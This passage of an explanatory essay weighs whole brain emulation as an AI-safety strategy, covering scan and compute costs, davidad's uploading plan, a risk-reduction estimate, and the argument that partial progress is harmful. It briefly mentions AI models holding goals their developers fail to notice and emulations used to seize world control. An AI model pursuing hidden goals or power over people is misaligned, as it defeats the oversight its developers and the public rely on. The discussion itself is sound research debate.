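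The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared brain emulation to a "whole-bird emulation". He objected that claiming engineers could make the copied bird vastly more efficient without understanding how it flies goes much further than proposing to copy it. He added that engineers who could make an emulated brain a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane could also make it smarter. By then they might know enough to build AI without the emulated brain.

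Distillation needs less understanding. Engineers would train a small network to reproduce what the emulation does, much as AI companies train small models on the output of large ones. The cost depends on the training data available. If the brain divides neatly into regions, engineers can train a replacement for each region on its incoming and outgoing spikes, which number tens of billions per second across the brain. If they have only the emulation's behaviour, they get about 10 bits per second. At $40,000 an hour, that is more than a dollar a bit, compared with 4 cents a bit for the answers that AI companies buy from experts.

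The memo's guess is that a network could learn to predict someone's next few seconds of behaviour fairly cheaply. It is much less certain that a network could cheaply learn how their beliefs change over months or years. Engineers might have to run the full emulation for that long to get the training data. Emulating a year would cost $350 million at human speed, or $70 million at five times human speed, which would take ten weeks. It may also be wrong to put a copy of a person through a year of experience just to produce data, if the copy can suffer.

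A compressed copy might also lose the emulation's value. A network trained only to match an emulation's behaviour would be a simulation, in effect a digital twin with unusually good records, and like other digital twins it could fail in situations the records did not cover.

### Why some researchers still want emulations

The remaining case for emulation is about trust. Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and many worry that alignment is progressing more slowly than AI. In 2023 David Dalrymple, known as davidad, presented what he called the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a written discussion of the plan between Dalrymple, Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the organiser. The organiser hoped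 that someone could run emulations of alignment researchers at faster speeds, instead of slowing AI down or making the researchers more productive.

An AI model could in principle do the same research, but it might have goals that its developers failed to notice. A faithful copy of a trusted person would start with that person's values. As a shortcut, the participants discussed training a large AI model to predict recordings of brain activity instead of text. They worried that such a model, like one trained on text, could behave unpredictably in situations unlike its training data. An emulation built from a brain's physical structure would not need to extrapolate from training data, because its behaviour would have the same causes as the original's.

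Dalrymple's plan depends on recording enough of that structure. He argued that thought is too fast for chemicals to diffuse far, so outside the synapses the signals that matter must be electrical, and must depend on proteins in the membranes of cells. He was about 70% confident that these proteins would be an obstacle, since dozens of kinds may matter and microscopists would have to label each one. He put the cost of light microscopes at

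600,000 microscopes × $200,000 = $120 billion

for a ten-year scan. Intense X-rays might do it for $3 billion with 300 machines, but they show shapes and very few proteins. The cheaper scan would work only if researchers could predict the proteins from the shapes.

The memo argues that the safety case is weak, partly because of the cost. One emulation running for a year would use $350 million of chips. At five times human speed, without rest, it would do about 22 working years of research. The same money would hire nearly 900 senior workers for a year. An emulation would have an advantage only if the work could not be divided among 900 people, or if it mattered that the emulation was of a particular person.

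The emulation might also not remain the same person. Common drugs and small genetic differences can change someone's mood, memory and way of thinking, so an emulation with slightly wrong update rules might be, in the memo's words, "effectively drunk or insane". Leaving out the update rules would prevent the emulated researcher from forming lasting memories. Even a perfect copy would wake up in a situation no human has faced. In 2008, Yudkowsky expected this to cause trouble and described emulations as smart people who seem nice at first and then all slowly go insane in the same way.

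The author also argues that researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a human. This is true of living humans, but an emulation's whole state would be in computer memory, as a language model's is, so engineers could copy it, test one copy to destruction and restore another from a saved version. Carl Shulman, who took part in the 2008 debate, pointed out that a government could use the same tools to select loyal emulations, keep them loyal, and take control of the world with them.

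Some researchers have suggested studying an emulation only to learn what human values are, which would need far fewer copies than using emulations for work. But there are already ways to learn about human values without killing anyone for a scan. Researchers can interview living people and run experiments with them, and language models have learned a great deal about human values from text.

### If advanced AI comes first

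Even a trustworthy emulation could not help with the arrival of advanced AI if it came afterwards. The memo breaks down how long the work would take if superintelligent AI already existed:

| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Working out how neurons behave and learn | 3–12 |
| Scanning, emulating and testing a mouse | 2–4 |
| Scanning and reconstructing a human brain | 2–4 |
| Total | 7–20 |

The stages mostly have to happen in order, so the author expects the first emulation to arrive about a year or more after the AI.

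The time for the human scan looks too short unless tens of thousands of microscopes are ready in advance. Finishing a scan of 16,000 microscope-years in four months would take 48,000 microscopes, and finishing it in two would take 96,000. The microscopes would cost between $8 billion and $24 billion, and factories now make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. A superintelligent AI might build them quickly or find a better method, but the author doubts that any method could read so much detail from a whole brain much faster.

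An emulation that arrived a year late could still matter if governments had stopped AI development in the meantime. The memo works out what $100 million spent on emulation research now would contribute in that case. Suppose the emulation would take T months after the halt begins, the money would save Δ months, and the halt has a chance h of collapsing each month. The money makes a difference only if the halt lasts until just before the emulation would otherwise have been ready. The chance of this is about

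h × Δ × e^(−hT)

which is greatest when h = 1/T. With T = 12 months and Δ = 0.3 months, it is 0.9% at most, and the author uses 0.3% as more realistic. Multiplying by the other guesses gives

10% (emulations are useful) × 10% (a halt happens) × 0.3% × 10% (the risk they remove) = 0.0003%

as the reduction in the risk of catastrophe. All four numbers are very uncertain. Someone who thought that emulations had an even chance of being useful and a halt an even chance of happening would get a figure 25 times higher, though still under a hundredth of one percent. The saving of 0.3 months matters more. If early research could bring the emulation forward by six months, the result would be 20 times higher before changing anything else.

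### Could the research do harm?

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is more pessimistic. Its author thinks a finished emulation would be extremely useful and well worth its risks, but that partial progress towards one is dangerous. Long before researchers can copy a whole person, they will be able to copy parts of what makes brains intelligent, such as how a neuron learns over hours. AI companies could put those parts into their own systems, which would have none of the person's values. On this view, solving between 5% and 95% of the problems makes the world more dangerous, and a project is far more likely to stall in that range than to finish.

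Filling gaps in the brain data with machine learning would make this worse. It is easier to train a component that works than one that works as a human brain does, so the patches would make the emulation more capable without making it more human. Keeping the whole project secret until it succeeded would avoid the leak, but the author thinks it would be too large and take too long to keep secret.

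By the memo's estimate, $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day, because neuroscience has contributed so little to AI. According to the harm argument, that contribution has been small because brain emulation is not yet advanced enough for AI researchers to borrow from. Past experience can't show which view is right. But the better de novo AI becomes without help from neuroscience, the less a discovery about the brain is likely to add to it.

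The type of research also matters. One commenter on the post agrees that emulation research is probably harmful by default, but makes an exception for mapping the connections of whole brains and is enthusiastic about some such projects. The post's author is slightly inclined to agree, because researchers can map a brain's connections without working out how it learns.
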